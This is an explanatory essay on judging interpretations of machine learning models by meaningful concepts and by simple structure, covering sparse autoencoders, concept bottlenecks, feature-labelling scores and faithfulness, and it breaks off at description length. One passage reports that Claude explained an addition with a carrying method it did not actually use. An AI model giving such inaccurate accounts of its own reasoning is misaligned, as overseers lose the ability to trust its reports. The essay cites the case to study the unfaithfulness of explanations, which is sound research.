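# Meaningful Concepts and Simple Structure as Criteria for Interpretations of Machine Learning Models

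## What is judged, and by which two kinds of criteria

An interpretation of a machine learning model explains all or part of the model in terms that a person should be able to understand. Researchers produce interpretations because modern models reach their outputs through calculations that nobody wrote by hand and nobody can follow just by looking at them. There are two different ideas about what makes an interpretation good: that its parts match concepts its reader already has, or that it is small and simply built, whatever its parts mean. The word "interpretable" covers both, and Lipton (2016) concluded in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that it refers to several distinct things.

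### Networks, activations and features

Most of the models in question are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The input, such as a photograph or a loan application, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer takes a list x and computes a new list h = σ(Wx + b) by multiplying x by stored weights W, adding stored constants b, and applying a simple nonlinear function σ, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It then passes h to the next layer. The last list is the output, such as a severity grade for an x-ray or a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights and constants a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers design the training procedure but do not choose what the numbers passed between layers represent.

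The numbers in the middle are the network's activations, which change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. Each position in the list of activations is a neuron, and interpretation would be much easier if each neuron tracked one recognisable thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, illustrates this with a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when someone alters it. Many neurons respond strongly to several things with no obvious connection, so researchers often look for directions instead. The activations of a layer with d neurons form a point h in d-dimensional space, and a direction φ in that space is a particular mixture of neurons. The product φᵀh measures how strongly the mixture is present.

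A feature is a unit, such as a neuron or a direction, into which someone decomposes this activity. Barez and colleagues add that a feature should predict the presence of some concept, and that changing the feature should affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test of this kind on the company's model Claude. Claude was completing a rhyming couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit". When the researchers subtracted the part of Claude's internal state that represented "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit".

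A concept is a category of inputs, such as pictures of dogs or words of praise. It need not have a name in a human language.

Someone who interprets a machine learning model presents a reader with a set of connected parts and claims that the model, or a piece of it, works like that. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". An interpretation can be global, covering the patterns in the whole model, or local, covering one decision, such as why a particular applicant did not get a loan. A short list of rules can serve as its own interpretation, but for a large network somebody has to build a description or constrain the network's design beforehand.

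### Two sources of parts

A sparse autoencoder supplies parts for a network that already exists. It is a second network, which learns to copy the first one's activations by way of a much longer list of numbers. An encoder turns the activations h into that longer list, z, often four to eight times the length of h. A decoder then rebuilds h as a sum of fixed directions, one for each entry of z and weighted by that entry. Training minimises

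‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt copy. The squared term penalises bad copies. The term with λ penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. What comes out is a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active on any one input; in a popular variant that fixes the number outright, common settings run from 32 to 150. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. Names come afterwards, when a person or a language model looks through the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and works out what they have in common. Barez and colleagues report that many such features are easier to make sense of than single neurons, but also that features can duplicate one another and that many may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

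With a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts before training begins. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks of the form ŷ = f(g(x)), where g predicts a fixed set of named concepts from the raw input x, and f computes the output ŷ from those predictions alone. For knee x-rays there were ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the output was a grade of arthritis. For photographs of 200 bird species there were 112, such as wing colour. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can therefore overwrite that value and see how the grade changes. Accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network. On x-rays the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error (0.418 against 0.441), and on birds the best one was wrong 19.9 per cent of the time against 17.5. Labelling every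 concept is expensive, however, so many recent versions get their concept lists from language models, as Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). Labels also don't guarantee that the network learns the concepts as intended. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined which parts of the input drove the concept predictions and found that they did not correspond meaningfully to the concepts.

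Barez and colleagues say that concept bottleneck models impose a semantic constraint, whereas the designers of some other networks impose a structural one, such as sparsity. The same distinction applies to the standards people use to judge an interpretation once they have it.

### The two criteria

A meaning-based criterion measures how well the parts of an interpretation correspond to concepts its reader has. A structural criterion depends on the interpretation's size and form, such as the number of parts and connections, regardless of what the parts mean.

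The two kinds of criteria can change independently. If every name in an interpretation is consistently replaced with an arbitrary symbol, its structural score cannot change, because it has the same number of parts and they fit together as before, but its meaning-based score collapses. If the interpretation instead becomes ten times longer with the same vocabulary, only its structural score suffers, because each part still corresponds to a familiar concept as well as it did. Unlike a count of parts, the meaning-based criterion also depends on the reader. For example, radiologists have the concept of "joint space narrowing", but most of their patients don't.

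Both criteria have forerunners in Lipton's paper. Lipton's decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation of a model have an intuitive explanation, such as a decision tree node that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This disqualifies even small models if their inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. But Lipton had reservations about decomposability. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether old age and infancy are also among the inputs, so a familiar input label is not enough to tell us what the input's weight means.

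The structural criterion is closer to what Lipton calls simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation needed to reach the output in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton argues that the limits of human cognition keep the vagueness within a few orders of magnitude. On this view, no type of model is inherently interpretable, and a sufficiently large linear model or deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Simulatability depends on what a person can do with a model, but a structural score is a count made without testing anyone, so it is useful only to the extent that it predicts what a person can do.

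### One loan classifier, four explanations

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to approve or refuse loans, and a loan officer receives four explanations of it. Assume for now that all four match the classifier equally well.

| | Familiar terms | Meaningless variables |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Refuse if debts exceed 40 per cent of yearly income, or if the applicant missed a payment in the past year. Otherwise approve. | Refuse if A3 exceeds 0.4, or if A9 equals t. Otherwise approve. |
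| Long | A decision tree of 63 yes-or-no questions about income, debts, savings, rent, employment and past loans. | The same tree of 63 questions, with A1 to A15 in place of the words. |

The right-hand column is realistic. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Credit Approval* data set holds 690 credit card applications with 15 features, and its donors replaced all the feature names and values with meaningless symbols to protect confidentiality.

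An applicant might earn 40,000 a year, owe 12,000 and have missed a payment in March. Under the short rule in familiar terms, debts at 30 per cent of income are acceptable, but the missed payment means refusal. Under the short rule in symbols, A3 is 0.3 and A9 is t, which also means refusal. Each rule requires two comparisons, and a careful clerk would get both right. But if the officer knows that the missed payment decided the matter, he or she can ask whether the bank itself caused it, or tell the applicant what to put right. The officer can do neither knowing only that A9 equals t, and cannot rule out that A9 records the applicant's sex.

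If the long tree in familiar terms is balanced, with 63 questions leading to 64 endpoints, each applicant meets only six of the questions, so the officer can easily follow any single decision. Saying what the tree does in general is much harder. To find out whether it ever refuses someone with no debts, for instance, the officer may have to check all 64 paths. Lipton noted that a decision tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of one pass through it, and suggested there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on total size and the other on the length of a pass. The model's form matters as well as its size. If the bank had used a table of 63 entries, each adding points to a score, every decision would have needed all 63. Even the long tree in symbols lets the officer work out one applicant's result in six steps, though the officer could say almost nothing about that result.

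The short rule in familiar terms ranks highest under both criteria, and the long tree in symbols ranks lowest. The short rule in symbols ranks above the long tree in familiar terms under a structural criterion, but below it under a meaning-based one.

"Meaningless" can also describe two different situations. The columns of the credit data once had names, which a codebook would restore, whereas a direction inside a neural network may never have had a name, and there may be no codebook for it.

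### Agreement with what people know

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) divide interpretability into three aspects. Syntactic interpretability is the user's ability to grasp what a model encodes. They consider one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. Epistemic interpretability is the model's agreement with existing knowledge. A model is better in this respect if it violates fewer of the constraints imposed by the user's prior knowledge. Pragmatic interpretability is whether the model serves the user's purpose. They treat each aspect as a prerequisite for the next.

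Their examples are two models of the weather. In the first, the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. This model is very easy to apply but contradicts everything people know about the weather. In the second, tomorrow will be about as warm as today. This model is also easy to apply and fits experience well enough, but hardly anyone would find it a satisfying explanation of a forecast.

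The epistemic aspect differs from the meaning-based criterion, though both concern what the reader already has in mind. The odd-days rule meets the meaning-based criterion because everybody has the concepts "day", "odd-numbered" and "temperature", and it is short enough to meet any structural criterion. Its fault is the connection it draws between those concepts. The epistemic aspect concerns whether what a rule asserts agrees with prior knowledge, not just whether its concepts are meaningful. A rule must have meaningful concepts before it can agree or conflict with what the reader believes. A loan officer who does not know what A3 refers to cannot compare "Refuse if A3 exceeds 0.4" with their beliefs about credit.

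It is also risky to reward interpretations for agreeing with prior knowledge. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The statement that asthmatic patients had a lower risk was accurate for the model, and also for the data, in which they died less often because they received more aggressive treatment. If the model had been used to decide who needed treatment most, it would have steered care away from them. Anyone who graded interpretations by their fit with medical knowledge would have marked down this statement, although it was the one doctors most needed to read. Readers could object to it only because it used a word they knew, "asthma".

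### Faithfulness and plausibility

None of this guarantees that an interpretation is true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An interpretation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a program that learns from human-written explanations to write one for each of a model's decisions. Suppose the bank installs such a program, and it writes "debts too high for income" for a refusal that was based on the applicant's postcode. That explanation is false, even though it is short, uses familiar words, and agrees with what people know about lending.

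Real models produce such explanations. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Inside the model, they instead found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit exactly.

This case shows a weakness in a popular test of explanations, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. A person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. Someone who believed the explanation about carrying the 1 would correctly predict 95. Many tests of faithfulness assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, but this is false at least for addition.

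People also cannot detect unfaithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They give the same warning about experiments that measure how well people perform a task with the help of an explanation. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect how the model worked. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show that their explanations are understandable but pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards explanations for being persuasive.

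Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure faithfulness by degrees, because an interpretation approximates the model and so loses information, and they expect strict faithfulness to remain out of reach. The assumption made earlier about the bank then no longer holds. The short rule might match the classifier on 90 applicants in 100 and the long tree on 99. A rule that approves everyone would be shorter than either. Comparing interpretations by size or vocabulary therefore makes sense only when they are about equally faithful, or when someone has decided how much faithfulness to give up. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still have only indirect proxies for faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from one task or model to the next.

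## Meaningful concepts as a criterion and how they are measured

Meaning-based criteria vary in strength. The weakest requires only that someone can give a part of the model a label. A stronger version requires the label to predict when the part is active, and the strongest requires the label to mean to the reader what it means in the model. Suppose a feature in the bank's classifier is active for applicants who rent their homes, and an analyst who has looked at a few of these applicants labels it "financially insecure". This label meets the weakest version, and if most renters in the town are short of money, it also predicts fairly well when the feature is active. But it fails the strongest version, because a loan officer would apply those words to a homeowner with heavy debts and not to a rich tenant, and so would misread any explanation that used them.

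The word intrusion test checks the weakest version of the criterion. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) describes its use on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The tester takes the five words that score highest on one position in the list, adds a word that does not belong, and asks people to find it. With "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "quickly" and "toilet", people easily pick out "quickly", because the rest are parts of a house. In another model, the top words for one position were "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search", and it is hard to see what they have in common. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) applies the same idea to sparse autoencoder features, without written labels. Passing the test shows that a feature's strongest examples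 have a common theme, but not what the feature does on other inputs.

### Overlap with labelled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured the second version for networks that process images. A unit in these networks produces a map of activations, one for each region of the picture, so researchers can see where in the picture it responds. Bau and colleagues first assembled a collection of pictures in which people had marked examples of known concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts included 584 kinds of object, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures and 11 colours. For each unit, they then found the activation level that it exceeds in only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole collection. Finally, they enlarged each activation map to the size of its picture, kept the region above that level, and compared it with the region people had marked for each concept.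 The score is intersection over union:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Here M is the set of pixels where the unit is above its threshold, and L is the set of pixels labeled with the concept, both taken over all the relevant pictures. If M has 1,000 pixels, L has 800, and they share 450, their union has 1,000 + 800 − 450 = 1,350 pixels, and the score is 450/1,350 ≈ 0.33.

The same counts also give precision, the share of the unit's pixels that lie on the concept (here 45 per cent), and recall, the share of the concept's pixels that the unit covers (here 56 per cent). Intersection over union combines the two, so it does not show which kind of mistake a label makes. A unit that covered all 800 of the concept's pixels and 1,600 others would also score 0.33, as would a unit that covered only 267 pixels, all on the concept.

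Real scores are often lower than this. The units that Bau and colleagues display on their website, with labels such as "dog" and "train", score between about 0.09 and 0.29. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04, which two regions of 1,000 pixels each exceed if they share 77 pixels. They report that moving the cut-off changes how many units qualify but not how networks rank, so the count is useful for comparing networks. However, passing the cut-off is weak evidence that a particular unit is a dog detector in the ordinary sense.

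People mostly agreed with the labels in the later layers. Paid raters looked at 15 pictures with a unit's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that had a recognisable theme, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in the last of the five layers tested, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor first-layer result to their collection, which had too few colours and textures to describe what early units respond to. With any fixed list of concepts, a unit that tracks a concept missing from the list scores badly, even if every reader would recognise the concept at once.

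They also tested whether the labels depended on the choice of units. They replaced each unit in a layer of 256 with a random mixture of all 256, using a rotation that the next layer could undo. The network's outputs stayed the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ greatly on a meaning-based criterion. The drop is also evidence against the suspicion that people could find a concept in any direction they looked at.

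Researchers still use lists of concepts, now with better protection against chance matches. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) studied TabPFN, a network for tabular data, on records from a hospital emergency department, using standard diagnosis codes as concepts. They measured how much information a neuron's activation gives about whether a patient has a diagnosis, and what share of the neuron's information about all the diagnoses concerns that one. They then shuffled the patients' diagnoses many times to see how high the scores would go by chance. Fewer than 1 per cent of neurons scored significantly higher than chance on both measures. One of these neurons responded to a group of disorders of fluid and salt balance, and much less to the closely related diagnosis of volume depletion. The second measure still depends on the list of diagnoses, because a neuron looks more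 specialised when the list is shorter.

### Labels written by language models

A language model can label a feature in its own words, without a list of labels to choose from. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely used system for this. They ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model and recorded where each sparse autoencoder feature was active. For each feature, they gave another language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. To test the description, they gave it to a scoring model with new snippets, but without the activations, and asked the model to work out where the feature was active.

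There are several versions of the scoring task:

| Score | What the scoring model has to do | How the result is expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the feature is active on each token | Correlation with the true activations, where 0 is chance |
| Detection | Pick out the snippets that activate the feature | Accuracy or a similar measure, where 0.5 is chance |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit the description | As for detection |
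| Purity | Grade how well snippets of ordinary text fit the description | Whether the snippets with the highest activations are the ones that fit |

Simulation is the oldest method of scoring a feature's description. In the version that *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, researchers cut 64-token fragments from web pages, measure the feature's activation on every token, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 proposes a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the activations on five fragments that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

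Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation, and their scores do not always agree with simulation scores. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature was described as responding to web addresses that contain query parameters. This description scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because a marked link is easy to tell from other marked text, but only 0.19 on simulation, which required the scoring model to predict which pieces of the address activated the feature. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word but was too vague about the sentences in which the feature was active.

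Typical scores are well above chance but far from perfect. Paulo and colleagues found a median of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while descriptions assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports almost the same medians, 0.76 and 0.75, for features of a small Llama model. With equal numbers of active and inactive snippets, a score of 0.75 means the scoring model misjudged one snippet in four. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted their snippets, the rank correlation between their ratings and the scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

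Scores for single features are much less reliable than these medians suggest. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features while changing the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, or their wording. The averages changed little in most conditions. On the small model Pythia-160M, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But for simulation scores on that model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, and the design of the sparse autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. On three of the four scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Choosing features to study because they scored well therefore relies largely on luck. Fuzzing, which agreed best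 with people in the earlier study, was unreliable under every change, even when only the wording of the descriptions changed.

The test material may also contain shortcuts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features. In 91 per cent of the active snippets, which were 17 tokens long, the strongest activation fell on the ninth token. A rule that gave "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without using the description, had an accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had received the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked because the website had not stored them, but a rule that only counted the marks, and so did not need their exact positions, reached 0.969. These results do not prove that the language models used the shortcut, and in the few cases where it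 pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely gave that answer. But the results do mean that 0.838 is not impressive by itself. On ordinary text cut at random points, which removes the shortcut, one scoring model reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions evidently carry information, though less than one might infer from the stored scores.

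### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Features often activate weakly on inputs that have little to do with their strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples were all about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A language model's description based on those examples scored 0.74 on detection. Given examples of every strength, the language model added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. The first description was sensible, and a person who saw only the strongest examples would have had no reason to doubt it.

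This mistake is easy to miss if the test also relies on strong examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that simulation scores fell significantly when the test used only random fragments instead of a mixture of random and strongly activating ones, although the learned features still scored higher than the alternatives. Network Dissection has the same problem, since its threshold discards all but the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations. More recent procedures sample the whole range of activations. For *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers sorted documents into bins by how strongly they activated a feature, with an extra bin for documents that did not activate it. They wrote the description from samples of every bin and then asked a language model to predict each new document's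 bin.

Sampling examples from the whole range can instead make descriptions too broad. For one of Paulo and colleagues' features, the strongest examples led to a description about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. Examples of every strength led to a description about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which fits nearly any English sentence. It scored 0.54 because it fitted the inactive snippets just as well. Some published descriptions are almost as broad. One feature's label in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* begins with "a wide variety of conversational and narrative fragments".

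Scoring precision and recall separately shows whether a label is too narrow (high precision, low recall) or too broad (low precision, high recall). But precision depends on how many inactive examples there are and where they come from. For example, a feature labelled "food" might be active only on mentions of leftovers. A test with 100 active snippets and 100 random inactive ones might include three inactive snippets about food. The label then has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 100/103, or 97 per cent. In a million snippets of ordinary text, of which 100 activate the feature and about 30,000 mention food, recall is still 100 per cent, but precision is about 0.3 per cent.

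One remedy is to choose inactive examples that resemble the active ones. The tests in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to 50 active snippets from across the range of strengths, 50 random inactive snippets, and up to 50 harder inactive snippets on which another feature with a similar direction was active. For the leftovers feature, the harder snippets might be about fresh meals, and the label "food" would fail on them. Two language models each wrote descriptions and scored only the other's.

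### Transferring names to a particular person

In automated labelling, a language model replaces the human reader. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) object to leaving the human reader out. They define interpretability as the alignment of a machine's internal variables with one particular person's vocabulary.

In this causal account, factors in the world, such as an object's shape and colour, produce an image. The machine converts the image into its variables, and the person converts it into concepts. The person's concepts need not match the factors. A colour-blind person cannot distinguish some of the wavelengths that produced the image, and most people can call an apple red without knowing the biology of ripening. Communication works if the person's names for these concepts keep their meaning when applied to the machine's variables.

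They explain this with a game. The person gets a set of knobs, one for each concept, and a display of the machine's variables. Turning the "size" knob makes the object in the picture larger, and something on the display changes. If the person can work out which variable goes with which knob, the two can share a name. In the simplest case, where turning one knob does not affect the others, the variables are aligned if each has the form

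Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

where Mⱼ is the machine's variable, G_π(j) is the one factor paired with it, Nⱼ is random noise, and μⱼ is the function that connects them. There are two conditions. The first, D1, is that Mⱼ stays the same when someone changes all the other factors and holds its own factor fixed. The second, D2, is that Mⱼ on average moves in one direction as its factor increases, without turning back.

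The loan officer needs both conditions. A variable that rises with income and also with age fails D1. The officer would raise income, see the variable rise, call it "income", and later be puzzled by a poor pensioner with a high value. A variable that depends on income alone, but equals 7 for an income of 20,000, 2 for 30,000 and 9 for 40,000, meets D1 and fails D2. The officer would know that it was related to income but not whether a high value meant rich or poor. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard: whatever makes an apple "larger" for the user must also raise the model's score for size. Variables that meet D1 are also free of concept leakage, in which a variable carries information about something other than the concept it is named after.

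Factors are often connected. For example, heating metal also changes its colour. Marconato and colleagues extend the account to such cases by requiring the machine's variable for colour to change when the person raises the temperature. They also let a machine combine related factors, for instance by storing a position as an angle and a distance, provided the person can follow the conversion.

The strongest version of the criterion is currently much easier to define than to measure. One method fits a linear formula that predicts the factors from the machine's variables, and checks that each variable helps to predict only one factor. It wrongly penalises variables that have a curved relationship to their factor. Marconato and colleagues would prefer to test the two conditions separately, D1 by changing factors one at a time and D2 by checking whether larger changes in a factor go with larger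 changes in its variable. But somebody has to be able to make those changes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Marconato and colleagues also acknowledge that no existing measure suits concepts that influence one another.

"Meaningful Concepts and Simple Structure as Criteria for Interpretations of Machine Learning Models" doesn't claim that alignment is all a reader needs. A person can misunderstand perfectly aligned concepts through inattention or because there is too much information, so a structural criterion is still useful. Readers also don't need perfect alignment. People converse successfully with slightly different meanings for the same words, and only the concepts that appear in explanations have to be aligned.

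### Confirmation bias and the semantic match test

Readers of an explanation often supply the label themselves. A feature attribution method gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output, and for images these numbers are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders and sees heatmaps that highlight fat in the liver. Fatty liver is a known metabolic condition, so the clinician may conclude that the model has learned to recognise it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence because it agrees with what one already expects.

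In *Semantic match*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) use an example from earlier work to show how little such a heatmap may establish. The heatmap explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky highlights the dog's face and paw, which seems reasonable, but the heatmap explaining why the same picture might show a transverse flute looks almost identical. They point out that this problem is much less serious for tabular data. If a model gives great importance to systolic blood pressure, every clinician knows which quantity that is. A single pixel has no such meaning, so readers have to guess which pattern of pixels the heatmap stands for.

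The semantic match test turns the guess into a testable hypothesis. Suppose a heatmap for a picture of a dog seems to highlight the tail. The researcher collects all the pictures that have similar heatmaps and all the pictures that contain tails, then calculates precision and recall again, this time for a label that the reader thought of. If 40 pictures have similar heatmaps, 50 contain tails, and 30 do both, precision is 30/40 = 0.75 and recall is 30/50 = 0.6. Because the cut-off for "similar" is arbitrary, Cinà and colleagues also rank all the inputs by similarity and calculate the AUC, which is the probability that a random input that fits the hypothesis ranks above a random one that doesn't.

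They first tried the test on artificial data with three inputs, in which the third input reversed the effect of the first. The hypothesis was that a certain pattern of attributions marked the cases where the reversal applied. The AUC was 0.99, but the explanations for those cases were scattered because the similarity measure included the second input, which was irrelevant to the hypothesis. When they excluded it, the median distance between explanations fell from 0.20 to 0.09 and the AUC was still 0.92. The reader's interpretation was right, but confirming it required care in choosing which inputs to compare.

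The second experiment used pictures of coloured rectangles and a network that classified the red one as big or small for its picture with 91.5 per cent accuracy. A few heatmaps suggested that the network focused on the right shapes. Cinà and colleagues tested hypotheses about the share of attribution that fell on the red shape, such as "at least 10 per cent" and "less than 5 per cent with a correct prediction". They concluded that the network relied too little on the red shape and was probably using some accidental pattern in the data. The high AUC values add little support, because both the hypotheses and the measure of similarity used the share of attribution on the red shape and so were bound to agree fairly well. The main evidence is the small shares themselves, which are a good reason not to trust a first impression of a heatmap.

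Cinà and colleagues note that the test is informative only if the attributions are reasonably faithful to the model.

### Features of untrained networks

Even an accurate label on a real feature may have little to do with what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They took models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and made versions without some or all of the trained weights. In some, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In others, they kept only the trained weights that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. They also used the models as they were before training. Then they trained sparse autoencoders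 on all these versions, had a language model describe 100 features from each, and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained version did better. Heap and colleagues also included a control that replaced each occurrence of a token with a new list of random numbers, even when the same word recurred. Scores there were close to chance, so the scoring procedure did not give everything a high score.

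Part of the explanation is that many features of the random networks were active on only one token or a handful of them. A random network still converts the same word into similar numbers each time, so a sparse autoencoder can learn a feature for that word. The description "active on the word 'because'" is then true and predicts the feature's activity very well. In the trained networks, features in later layers were active on an increasingly wide range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. The fuzzing score did not measure this difference in abstractness.

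The labels still met the second version of the criterion, and they probably came close to the third, since everyone knows the word "because". But the finding undermines the inference from high label scores to the conclusion that a sparse autoencoder has uncovered what training taught the network. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. When Paulo and colleagues kept the network trained but made the sparse autoencoder random, the median scores fell to 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. High scores therefore require a sparse autoencoder that has been fitted to its network, but the network need not have learned anything, because the text itself has enough regularity to produce them.

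Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running an untrained network alongside the trained one to see how much training adds to a score. They also suggest reporting how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, as a rough sign of how abstract the feature is. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, compares trained and untrained versions of a Pythia model with a billion weights. The trained network's label scores were only slightly higher, but it did significantly better on most of the tests that used known labels, including a test of whether a few features are enough to predict a known property of the text.

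Another reply is to test what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues alter a feature while the model is writing. They then check whether a second model assigns the feature's description a higher probability given the resulting text than given text written without the change. Features that did badly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this test. One of them had no simple description in terms of the text that activated it, but increasing its activation made the model produce words about reputation.

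## Simple structure as a criterion and how it is measured

The simplest structural measures are counts. In a rule set, people can count the rules or their conditions. In a decision tree, they can count all the questions or only those on the longest path, which gives the tree's depth. Researchers who study neural networks count the nonzero weights, the features active on one input, or the edges in a circuit, which are the connections within the part of a network that performs a particular task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this kind of count parsimony.

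Different counts can rank the same explanations differently. For example, the 63 questions in the bank's balanced tree could instead be arranged in a chain, where each answer either decides the application or leads to the next question. The total number of questions would be the same, but an applicant might have to answer all 63 instead of six.

| Explanation of the loan classifier | Total size | Steps for one applicant |
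|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree | 63 questions | 6 |
| Chain of questions | 63 questions | Up to 63 |
| Balanced tree written out as rules | 64 rules with 384 conditions | 6 in the rule that applies |
| Points table | 63 entries | 63 |

The tree and the chain are equally simple when measured by total size, but the tree is as simple as a chain of six questions when measured by depth. Rewriting the tree as rules keeps every decision the same but produces 384 conditions, because every rule repeats the questions near the top of the tree.

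Software engineers met the same difficulty when they tried to measure how hard a program is to read. Cyclomatic complexity, one of the earlier measures, is the number of independent paths through a program, and it equals 64 for both the balanced tree and the chain. *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability* (Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy, 2025) surveys other measures, including how deeply a program nests conditions and how far a function's definition is from its use. Researchers who work with logic programs estimate how much mental effort it takes to run one by hand.

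For a sparse autoencoder, the number of active features resembles the depth of a decision tree, and the size of the dictionary resembles the total number of questions in the tree. Understanding one output requires only the active features, but understanding what the network can represent requires the whole dictionary. Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders by the number of active features, written L₀, and by how well they reconstruct the activations. This comparison doesn't account for dictionary size, so a larger dictionary looks better whenever it lowers L₀.

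### Description length

Description length measures all these quantities in one unit, the bit. Picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of 16 takes 4. According to the minimum description length principle, the best explanation of some data is the one with the smallest sum of the bits needed to state it and the bits needed to correct its mistakes.

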